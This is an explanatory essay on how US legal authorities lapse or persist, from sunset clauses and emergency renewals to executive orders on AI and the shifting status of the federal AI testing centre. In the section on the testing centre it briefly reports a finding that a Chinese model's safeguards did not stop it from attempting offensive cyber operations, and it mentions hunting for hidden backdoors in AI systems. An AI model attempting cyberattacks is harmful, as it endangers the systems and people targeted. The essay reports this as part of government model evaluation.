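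The one promising route to a long-term renewal was the yearly defence policy bill, which has become law every year for decades. The House passed its version in July with a ten-year extension, but the Senate's version has none. On November 1, 35 business groups asked the negotiators to keep the House's text. They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders have to exchange warnings just as quickly.

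*Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that on December 7 the Senate was preparing a single package that would combine stopgap funding with the defence bill and perhaps a renewal of Section 702. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said there was no time left to pass the bills one by one. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, and one group of conservative House members called the Senate's package "a mess". Bundling can help a measure pass despite a single opponent, but it also exposes the measure to disputes over the rest of the package, which in this case included money for military action against Iran.

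If Congress chose only another stopgap, the law would probably expire again soon. Trapnell reported that the White House had suggested funding the government until March 31, while some Democrats wanted a deadline in February. A change of committee chairman in January could matter more than either date. Paul might move to lead another committee, and Peters is retiring. The law's text and the number of votes it needs would stay the same, but a new chairman could let the committee vote on it.

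### The chemical security programme

Congress revived the information-sharing law after each lapse. It did not revive another security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, after an objection from the same senator in 2023.

Congress created the chemical standards in 2006 because it feared that terrorists might attack plants holding dangerous chemicals or steal from them. It authorised the programme for three years and then extended it repeatedly, the last time to July 27, 2023. By then the programme covered about 3,200 sites that the government rated as high-risk. Each site had to write a security plan, admit federal inspectors and have people with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

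On July 25, 2023, the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension. Supporters in the Senate then asked to pass it by unanimous consent, which one objection can stop, and Paul objected. The Senate left for its summer break without a vote, and the programme lapsed.

From then on, inspectors could enter a site only if the owner agreed. They could not require a security plan, order a company to fix a weakness or penalize one that refused. Companies could no longer send the government names to check against the watchlist. The federal cybersecurity agency said its inspectors had been making about 160 inspections a month, and that more than a third had found at least one gap in security. The agency still offered free advice to chemical companies that asked for it. The programme's rules remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but nobody had the power to enforce them. Two years after the lapse,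 Congress still had not restored that power.

Timing may explain part of the difference. The information-sharing law expired on the last day of the federal budget year, so congressional leaders could add its renewal to the funding bill that Congress had to pass soon afterwards. The chemical programme expired in late July, when no such bill was about to pass. By the time one came up in the autumn, the programme had already lapsed, and its supporters had to persuade Congress to reimpose obligations on industry. Business groups lobbied for the information-sharing law because it shields companies from lawsuits. Chemical manufacturers supported their programme too, but its lapse also freed them from inspections.

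The two laws also affected companies differently. The 2015 act removed a legal risk from sharing information that companies already had reasons to share, so much of the sharing could continue without it. The chemical standards required companies to do things that some would otherwise have skipped, and compulsory inspections end when the legal authority for them expires. An AI law could work in either way. Developers might keep warning each other about dangerous flaws for a while after a law protecting those who do so expired. But if a law requiring developers to admit government testers expired, testing would immediately depend on each developer's consent.

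### The independent counsel law

In 1999 Congress let a law on investigating senior officials expire after both parties had argued at length about whether to keep it. Congress had passed the law in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, in which President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him. When there were serious grounds to investigate a president or another senior official, the attorney general asked a panel of three judges to choose an outside prosecutor, called an *independent counsel*. The attorney general could remove this prosecutor only for good cause. Congress set the law to expire after five years, then renewed it in 1983 and 1987.

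The law had already lapsed once, in December 1992. Many Republicans were angry about the cost and length of the independent counsel's investigation into the Reagan administration's secret arms sales to Iran, and they threatened to filibuster its renewal. Congress revived the law in June 1994, and the next independent counsels investigated a Democratic president, Bill Clinton.

By early 1999 one of those investigations, under Kenneth Starr, had led to Clinton's impeachment, and both parties had seen the law used against their own side. Committees in both chambers held hearings on whether to renew it. Critics argued that a prosecutor with one target, no fixed budget and no deadline will keep looking until he finds something. Defenders replied that the public cannot trust an attorney general to investigate the president who appointed her. The attorney general, Janet Reno, had supported the law's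 revival but now opposed renewing it. Starr told a Senate committee in April that Congress should let the law expire.

A few senators from both parties proposed a narrower version, but it never came to a vote, and the law expired on June 30, 1999. The Justice Department had prepared rules letting the attorney general appoint a special counsel from outside the department, and these rules took effect as the law ended. Independent counsels already at work could finish their cases.

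### Telling a decision from an accident

The chemical programme and the independent counsel law formally ended in the same way, when a date passed and no renewal had become law. The Senate held no final vote on renewing either. To tell whether Congress meant a law to end, we have to look at what its members did before and after the date.

Hearings and public statements on the merits are good evidence that a legislature chose to let a law expire, and so is a replacement. The independent counsel law had both. In 2025, the Texas legislature did not pass either of the bills to continue the state's Lottery Commission, and the Sunset Advisory Commission records this as a decision to abolish it. A separate law supports that reading. Legislators moved the lottery to another department and gave the lottery a new closing date in 2029, which they would not have done if they had simply run out of time.

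It is harder to tell whether legislators meant to close the Texas Residential Construction Commission, which regulated home builders. The review staff recommended abolishing it in 2009, but the Sunset Advisory Commission voted to keep it with stronger powers. Legislators considered several ways to strengthen the regulation of builders but did not pass the bill, so the agency closed. The closure looks deliberate, because the same legislature saved six other agencies whose bills had failed. Since Texas legislators tend to save the agencies they want, a lapse there is easier to interpret than one in Congress.

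One person can also deliberately cause a lapse that almost everyone else does not want. Paul objected openly to the chemical programme, so its end was not an oversight. But 409 members of the House had just voted the other way, so it would be misleading to say that Congress decided to stop inspecting chemical plants. If both chambers had voted on a stand-alone renewal of the programme, it would very probably have passed, although the Senate's side of that is a guess. A stand-alone renewal of the information-sharing law would probably have passed too, given the unanimous committee vote in the House. The short extensions are weaker evidence, because members who voted for them were also voting to fund the government.

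Section 702 expired in June 2026, and two outlets explained the lapse differently. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* attributed it to inaction in Congress. *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026), from Techdirt, a critic of the surveillance, blamed President Trump for tying the renewal to a voting bill that he could not pass. Both accounts can be true, since Congress also fails to act when a bargain falls through. Neither describes a decision to end the surveillance, and in December Senate leaders were still looking for a way to renew the power.

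Whether Congress later restores an expired law is an unreliable sign of whether the law lapsed by accident. It is a good sign for the information-sharing law, which Congress restored within six weeks the first time and within days the second. But the chemical programme stayed lapsed although no majority had ever chosen to end it, and the independent counsel law came back 18 months after a determined minority had let it lapse in 1992. Supporters of an expired law need agreement at every veto point to bring it back, so a long absence may show only how hard it is to pass a bill.

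## What keeps an executive order on AI in force?

An executive order, unlike a law with an expiry date, stays in force without anyone's agreement, though one president can revoke it. In December 2020, seven weeks before his first term ended, President Trump ordered federal agencies to list the AI systems they use. Joe Biden, a Democrat, revoked dozens of Trump's orders but left this one alone, so it stayed in force through his four years in office without his having to renew it.

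Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, within hours of returning to office. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal it, whereas Biden had not objected to Trump's list of AI systems.

Some presidential decisions, mainly declarations of national emergency and orders that set up advisory committees, expire unless a president renews them. Because one official can renew them, an expiry date seems to matter much less than it did for the security laws in Congress.

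### Emergencies that end after a year

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president declare an emergency and use special powers that Congress has written into other laws. The most frequently used of these laws lets presidents freeze foreign assets and ban transactions with foreigners. An emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before that date, the president sends Congress a notice continuing it and publishes the notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

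Jimmy Carter declared the longest-running emergency on November 14, 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency stayed in force. Carter and each of his successors renewed it every year, and Trump's renewal in November 2025 was the 46th in a row. In the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025), Trump explained that relations with Iran had not yet normalized and that the agreements of January 1981 were still being carried out. The Federal Register published the *Notice of November 5, 2025* (2025) alongside renewals of two other emergencies, one about weapons of mass destruction and one about investment in certain Chinese companies.

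If each renewal had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of 46 in a row would have been less than 1%. Each renewal would have needed about a 98.5% chance to make 46 in a row as likely as not. The Iran emergency is an extreme case because it has lasted longest, but the notices for newer emergencies look just as routine. In the Federal Register's *Notice of May 7, 2026* (2026), Trump continued an emergency over Yemen that dates from 2012, still citing obstruction of a transfer of power that Yemen's parties agreed to in November 2011.

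Renewing an emergency is easy because the president needs no sponsor, committee or vote, and the staff can reuse most of last year's text. If the emergency lapses, the sanctions that rest on it lose their legal basis, and a foreign government could read the lapse as a concession. The officials who run the sanctions therefore have a strong reason to get the renewal notice to the president in time.

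One of the government's main powers over foreign technology also depends on a yearly notice. In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over the supply chain for communications and computing products, and gave the Commerce Department power to block purchases from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. Biden renewed the emergency every year of his term, and Trump renewed it again in 2025. Biden's Commerce Department used it in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. Biden had clearly looked at what he was renewing, because in June 2021 he revoked three orders that Trump had later issued under the same emergency against TikTok, WeChat and other Chinese apps.

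Presidents have used yearly renewals to replace a statute that Congress let expire. The law behind most American export controls lapsed in August 2001. George W. Bush declared an emergency and ordered the controls to continue, and he and his successors renewed the emergency by notice every August. The controls depended on these notices for 17 years, until Congress passed a permanent export control law in 2018.

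### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

The 1976 act originally let the House and Senate end an emergency by passing a resolution that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not use such resolutions to override the executive. Two years later Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto like any bill.

The act speeds these resolutions through committee and exempts them from the Senate filibuster, so a simple majority in each chamber can pass one. Both chambers did so in 2019, after Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall. The Senate voted 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds, so the member whose vote would have completed that majority, the pivotal member in Krehbiel's sense,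 sided with the president.

A majority can also suspend the fast track. In March 2025, House Republican leaders faced a resolution to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days toward the deadline for a vote, so the deadline never arrived.

Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023. Biden had opposed the resolution but signed it, a month before he planned to end the emergency himself. Congress can evidently end an emergency early when the president no longer cares much about the powers. When he does care, the one-year limit protects Congress very little, because the president must act to renew the emergency and he wants it to continue.

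### Advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 covers panels of outsiders who advise the government. A committee created by a president or an agency ends after two years unless its creator renews it. When Congress creates a committee by law, that law can set a different term.

Presidents renew their own committees in batches. On September 29, 2025, two years after Biden signed a similar order, Trump continued a list of them until September 30, 2027. These orders have kept some committees in existence for decades, including one on preserving the White House that President Johnson created in 1964.

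Renewing committees in a batch makes each renewal easier still, because nobody has to argue for any single committee. It also lets a president end a committee by leaving it off the list, without explaining why. A committee would end the same way if an aide forgot to list it.

A new AI advisory panel created by executive order would fall under this rule even if the rest of the order had no expiry date. In its third year, the order could still be in force but have no panel to give the advice it called for.

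### What Order 14110 required

In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies, from writing safety guidance to hiring AI specialists. He directed the Commerce Department, in the strictest provision, to require companies developing the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the finished models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

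Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Hardly any model in 2023 had used that much computing, so the rule would apply mainly to the next generation of models.

A president cannot require companies to report information without authority from Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government require information from companies to assess the industries that national defence depends on. Critics argued that Congress wrote the act to speed up production and that it did not authorize routine oversight of a commercial technology. No court ruled on the dispute. The Commerce Department began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September, but had not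 finished the rule when Trump took office.

Trump revoked Order 14110 in a single document that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Revocation therefore did not settle what would happen to those actions, each of which had its own default.

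| Product of Order 14110 | What it rested on | After January 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on powerful models | The order and the 1950 act | The proposed rule never took effect |
| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | A White House budget office memo | A new memo replaced them in April 2025 and kept some of them |
| Guide to the risks of generative AI | Publication by a standards agency | Revocation did not withdraw it |
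| Homeland Security's AI safety board | A decision by the department's secretary | The department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees |
| AI testing centre | A decision by the Commerce Department | It continued and later changed its name |

The budget office memo is the most telling of these. Trump ordered it revised within 60 days, and the new version dropped much of the old language. But agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and to test AI systems before using them for decisions with serious effects on people. Agencies had already filled those posts, and the new administration found a use for them.

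The company reports had no such support. The Commerce Department could have kept requesting them, because the 1950 act was still in force and an older order delegated the power to the department. But someone there had to finish the rule, and after January 2025 no one in charge wanted to.

### The statute behind the order

The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, counts at least 53 reauthorizations. At the first, in 1953, Congress let four of the original seven powers expire, including wage and price controls and the power to requisition property. The group also lists two lapses of the whole authorization in the last 40 years, one for ten months from October 1990 and one in the autumn of 2025.

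During the second lapse, the government lost powers including its authority to make contractors fill defence orders ahead of other customers. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* singles this out as the effect most contractors would feel. Only four sections of the act are exempt from the expiry date. One covers security reviews of foreign investment, but none covers the power to require information from companies.

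If Trump had left Order 14110 alone, it would have remained in force in October 2025, but its reporting duty would have lost its legal basis for about six weeks because the Defense Production Act had lapsed. Even when an executive order has no expiry date, its provisions can lapse with the statute they depend on. The president could not have fixed this with another order, since only Congress can extend the act.

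Congress revived the Defense Production Act in November 2025 until January 30, 2026, and then extended it to September 30. The stopgap bill that extended the information-sharing law also extended the act to the same date, December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The bill passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). Trump used the act again in October (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026).

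The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching one. Despite wide agreement that the act should continue, Congress has kept it in force through a series of short extensions, as it has with the information-sharing law.

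### The order of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own order on testing advanced models. He had pulled an earlier version amid concern that it could harm American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The signed order deals mainly with cybersecurity, and the testing is voluntary for companies.

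The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a review in which a developer would ask the government whether a model still in development is good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide this using classified tests. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

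The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. Trump also specified that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that releases its model without the review does not violate the order.

Agencies had 30 days for some tasks, such as setting up a clearinghouse where government and industry would coordinate the search for software flaws. They had 60 days to design the review framework. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) gives that deadline as August 1. The order stays in force even if an agency misses a deadline and leaves the task undone, whereas a sunset clause would end the order on a set date. Nobody can sue over the delay,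 because the order creates no rights that a court could enforce. All of the work also depends on funding from Congress.

The wording also gives the classified tests a slightly firmer default than the reviews, because agencies must "develop and maintain" the tests but only "design" the review framework. An agency that wrote a framework in July and never used it to review a model could argue that it had done what the president asked.

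On August 4, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Washington to go over a draft of the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework and intended to show the details only to a select group of companies. It was unclear whether the draft was final. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that rules for such an important technology should not be both secret and voluntary.

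Secrecy makes it hard to judge whether the order still works in practice. Anyone can confirm that it is in force, but outsiders cannot check how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took, or whether a developer ignored what the testers found. If the reviews stopped, outsiders might first learn of it from a company's remark.

### How voluntary the reviews are

Developers had reasons to cooperate that do not appear in the order. Forlini reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take two Anthropic models off the market, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and worked with the company on their security before they became available again. It then worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model. The government was therefore already reviewing models before the August meeting, without a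 finished framework.

The law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary arrangements like this one to become harder to refuse, because a company that stays out while its competitors take part may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, note that the order does not penalize companies for staying out, but that they could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. They also see some continuity with 2023, when Biden's White House obtained promises from leading developers to test their systems before release.

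The lawyers who made these forecasts were advising clients and have reason to dwell on what might go wrong, but the events of June support the forecasts. A developer that has watched the government pull a competitor's model from the market will probably consider 30 days of access a small burden. The cooperation may result more from the export controls than from the June order, and Congress gave export controls a permanent statutory basis in 2018.

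### What a later president would have to do

Trump's order has no expiry date, so a successor who wanted to keep it would not have to sign anything. The successor would still need people at the National Security Agency to update the tests as models improve, and officials whom the developers trust with unreleased products. Several departments developed the framework, and the White House brought the companies together to discuss it. If the next White House lost interest, the order would give companies no reason to contact the government.

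A president could revoke the order in a sentence, as Trump did with Order 14110. The order could also lose its effect less visibly. For example, the director of the National Security Agency could raise the classified threshold until no model qualified, leaving the order's public text unchanged. Trump himself could revoke the order or have the threshold raised before his term ends in January 2029.

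Revocation would not necessarily end the testing. The agency could keep studying AI models under its own powers, and developers could keep offering access if they valued the advice or feared export controls. Order 14110 is a fair guide, since its products lasted where an agency had the authority to continue them and still wanted to. The company reports ended once the Commerce Department lost interest in requiring them.

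A president who wanted to make the reviews compulsory would have a harder task. A new order could omit the disclaimer, which limits only what the June order authorizes, but the president would also need a statute that allowed the government to impose the duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports, which are a much lighter burden than holding back a release for 30 days. A successor who did the same would need Congress to have renewed the act and the courts to accept a reading of it that no judge has yet tested.

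## What happened to the US government's AI testing centre?

The testing centre, now called CAISI, has outlasted Executive Order 14110 by almost two years. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the same week as the order. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for technical standards and measurement. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorized the centre. Its money comes from the yearly spending laws.

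So if nobody makes a decision about the centre, it continues as long as it has funding. But the commerce secretary can rename it, change its work or close it without a vote in Congress. In that respect it is more like an executive order than the imaginary standing office, which only a new law could abolish.

### Survival under a new name

The institute's early work depended on companies' consent. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and carried out the first joint US-UK government evaluation of a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

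On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation, and found Lutnick's statement somewhat contradictory because it promised both that the centre would uphold national security standards and that such standards would not limit innovators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was less concerned. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the centre as keeping the same core mission under a new name.

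Both readings have support. The centre stayed in NIST and kept testing models under voluntary agreements. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now lists among the centre's duties looking for hidden backdoors in "adversary" systems and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

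The centre probably survived partly because it was easy to change. The new administration disliked the word "safety" and wanted more attention to China. It could rename the centre and shift its focus by announcement, so it had little reason to close an office whose testers it could use. A statute fixing the centre's name and duties would have made it harder to abolish, but would also have blocked the changes that made it acceptable to the new president.

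### The events of 2026

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre. The White House removed him four days into the job, and observers put this down partly to its hostility towards Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Chris Fall took over the same month, and on July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning.

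An official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the centre's acting director. He still held both posts in early November, when ABC News reported on the centre. The vacancy is itself a small lapse, since no law sets a deadline for filling it.

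Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* recounts a June 9 Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new order on AI testing. The department had already removed information in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) covered new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and later that month the department deleted the part of its website that described them, without giving a reason.

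Members of both parties objected. On June 30 Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter in which Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let the centre publish its research. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick on August 13 to ask why the centre had lost two leaders and why officials had blocked its reports.

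The centre still published some work after that, so ABC News' description of a centre that "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released a week after the Journal's story. In July it released a preliminary assessment, made jointly with the British institute, of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Khanna's letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) quotes the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. NIST has also posted the centre's advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. The draft is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

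The model assessments on NIST's pages from after June cover Chinese systems, so the pause seems to have mainly affected reviews of American models, where the public has most reason to want an independent opinion. It may also have affected some of the work on China. Khanna complained that the latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the president's own plan had required the centre to examine.

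The centre also had little influence over the government's biggest decisions about AI models that year. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and reports that they seem to have tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government used export controls to take it off the market. But the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently counted for little. According to the Brennan Center, the June order made three other bodies responsible for setting up classified tests: the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency. Transformer was arguing for a stronger centre, so it had a reason to emphasise the current one's weakness, but the order's division of work also suggests that the centre was weak.

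None of these changes needed a vote. A few people in the executive branch could remove a director, leave a post empty, delete a web page and hold back a report. The centre's legal position remained the same as in 2023.

### Moving closer to the president

In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a story from The Information, adds that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. By October the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and early that month he had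 announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported.

On November 8 ABC News, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

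There is some support for the hopeful view. A White House official told The Information that the move was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and the Mythos episode fits that explanation. Test results are more likely to affect a decision if the people who produced them take part in making it. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and Transformer attributes the institute's influence partly to such links. Kratsios has also supported the centre, telling a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources".

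But an informal arrangement can easily lapse, because it lasts only while the officials who made it stay in office and want it, and a successor would have no document to revoke or renew. The transfer would also take three senior people out of a small office that already lacks a permanent head. And if the centre's leaders answer to the president's advisers, they will probably find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses those advisers or a company they favour. If the hopeful view is right, the easiest sign to check would be more money for the centre, but its allocation had not changed by November.

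### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and up to $10 million for 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre has also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems, and is spending the loan over two years. That brings this year's total to about $15 million.

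ABC News puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American funding. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the loan, which raises the American figure from $10 million to $15 million. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

The centre's budget has stayed at $10 million while its work has grown, which is an example of policy drift. It has covered more developers and more Chinese models since 2024. Kratsios told the hearing that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies. The same budget is therefore likely to buy less testing each year. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1 under a stopgap funding bill, and the budget will rise only if someone includes an increase in a full appropriation.

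### Two bills that would write the centre into law

The centre's supporters in Congress have proposed writing it into law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill on AI policy of nearly 270 pages. Two weeks later Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), a short bill on the centre alone. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25.

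| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorized | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 |
| End of the section on the centre | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment |
| Income apart from appropriations | None provided | Fees from large developers and auditors |
| Role towards developers | Tests under voluntary agreements | Also licenses the auditors whom developers must hire |

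Both proposals contain a sunset clause. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the whole section that establishes the centre "shall terminate" five years after enactment. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, about nine months before the end of the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. The committee's record of the session lists eight amendments, including the substitute, and describes none of them as dealing with the end date.

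The clause could leave the centre in a weaker position after 2031 than it is in now. Today the centre continues until a secretary closes it. Once the section expired, a secretary who wanted to keep the centre would have to explain why the department could run an office whose legal basis Congress had chosen to end. The secretary could answer that the centre is older than the statute and that Congress had left the department's earlier powers alone. The bill does not settle the point, and a secretary who disliked the centre could treat the expiry as an instruction to close it.

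However, the bill would bar the secretary from abolishing the centre for five years. It would also entitle the director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. Those rights might have helped in the Mythos episode. Transformer argues that a statute would protect the centre from political influence and help it attract staff.

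The protection would not have covered most of what went wrong in 2026. The secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, and the bill's three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment. The director "may" release an evaluation if he thinks it appropriate, but would not have to. The centre would have no regulatory power, and developers could decline to let it test their models. The White House could still keep the centre quiet if the director cooperated.

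The committee agreed on the centre much more easily than on its budget. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer points to a House rule that capped new authorizations at $20 million. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts the centre could hire outside normal government pay rules. He said nobody yet knew the right number.

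Whichever figure Congress authorized, it would still have to appropriate the money every year. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) includes one provision that would change this default. The centre could charge fees to large AI developers and to the auditors it licenses, up to the cost of its work, and spend them without a further appropriation. It would have to issue a rule to set the fees, and its power to collect them would end with the rest of the section after three years.

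Neither proposal was close to becoming law. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no step for H.R. 9363 after the committee vote in June. The larger draft lost most of its chance of passing because many Democrats rejected its limits on state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee has text for its own bill, which would write the centre into the law that governs NIST. Bills that have not passed die when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them, and the 29 committee votes would count only as a sign of support.

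The models of gridlock discussed earlier suggest that a measure with this much agreement should pass whatever the default, but they assume that someone brings it to a vote. If nobody does, the centre continues as it is now, with a yearly appropriation but no founding law. Members who mildly support the measure can be fairly comfortable with delay, because they can see that the centre will still be there next year.

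### Why the British institute took a different path

The UK AI Security Institute also began without a founding statute. Ministers set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the department responsible for technology. Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024, and in February 2025 the new ministers changed "Safety" in the name to "Security". The US and UK bodies both started in the same month, continued after a change of governing party and dropped "Safety" from their names. The British institute also lacks direct regulatory powers.

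By July 2026, the British institute had more than three times the American centre's staff. Transformer reports that the institute's work informs regulation and that it cooperates closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This comparison may be unfair, because the American centre could have reported findings privately.

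Both institutes were founded with the same default, which was to continue until the minister or secretary in charge decided to close them, so the default cannot explain this difference. The lack of a permanent head cannot explain much either, since an interim director, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, took over the British institute in September 2025.

Political support and the way each body is funded probably explain more. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally count on Parliament to approve its spending plans, so ministers who want a large institute can fund one. Kratsios can tell Congress that the American centre needs more money, but he cannot appropriate it. British ministers also gave the institute's staff senior roles elsewhere in government, while the White House removed the American centre's new director in his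 first week.

The same difference makes a founding statute less valuable in Britain. In Tsebelis's terms, a British majority government is close to being a single veto player, and could repeal an act about as easily as it could close an institute that had no founding act. In the United States, a statute would mean that the House and the Senate also had to agree before the centre could close.

Two cases are too few to separate these causes, and the institutes also differ in a way unrelated to law. Most of the leading developers are American, so a critical report from the US institute can affect companies that the president sees as national champions in a race with China and that have easy access to his advisers. The British government has less to lose when its institute publishes an awkward finding about a firm in California.

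## How can an oversight body stop working while its founding law stays in force?

A founding statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the AI testing centre, but the centre would still need funding every year and someone to choose its director. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment by ending the office's funding. The statute that created the office is still in force more than thirty years later.

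Any permanent body needs others to keep approving its funding and filling its posts. Some advisory bodies also need an official to renew their charter or their members' terms.

Suppose a body needs four such acts a year, and each has a 95% chance of happening on time, independently of the others. The body has an 81% chance of getting through one year without a gap, but only a 13% chance of getting through ten. A permanent founding law doesn't change those odds. The body may recover from a gap, though, and how long the gap lasts depends on who can end it.

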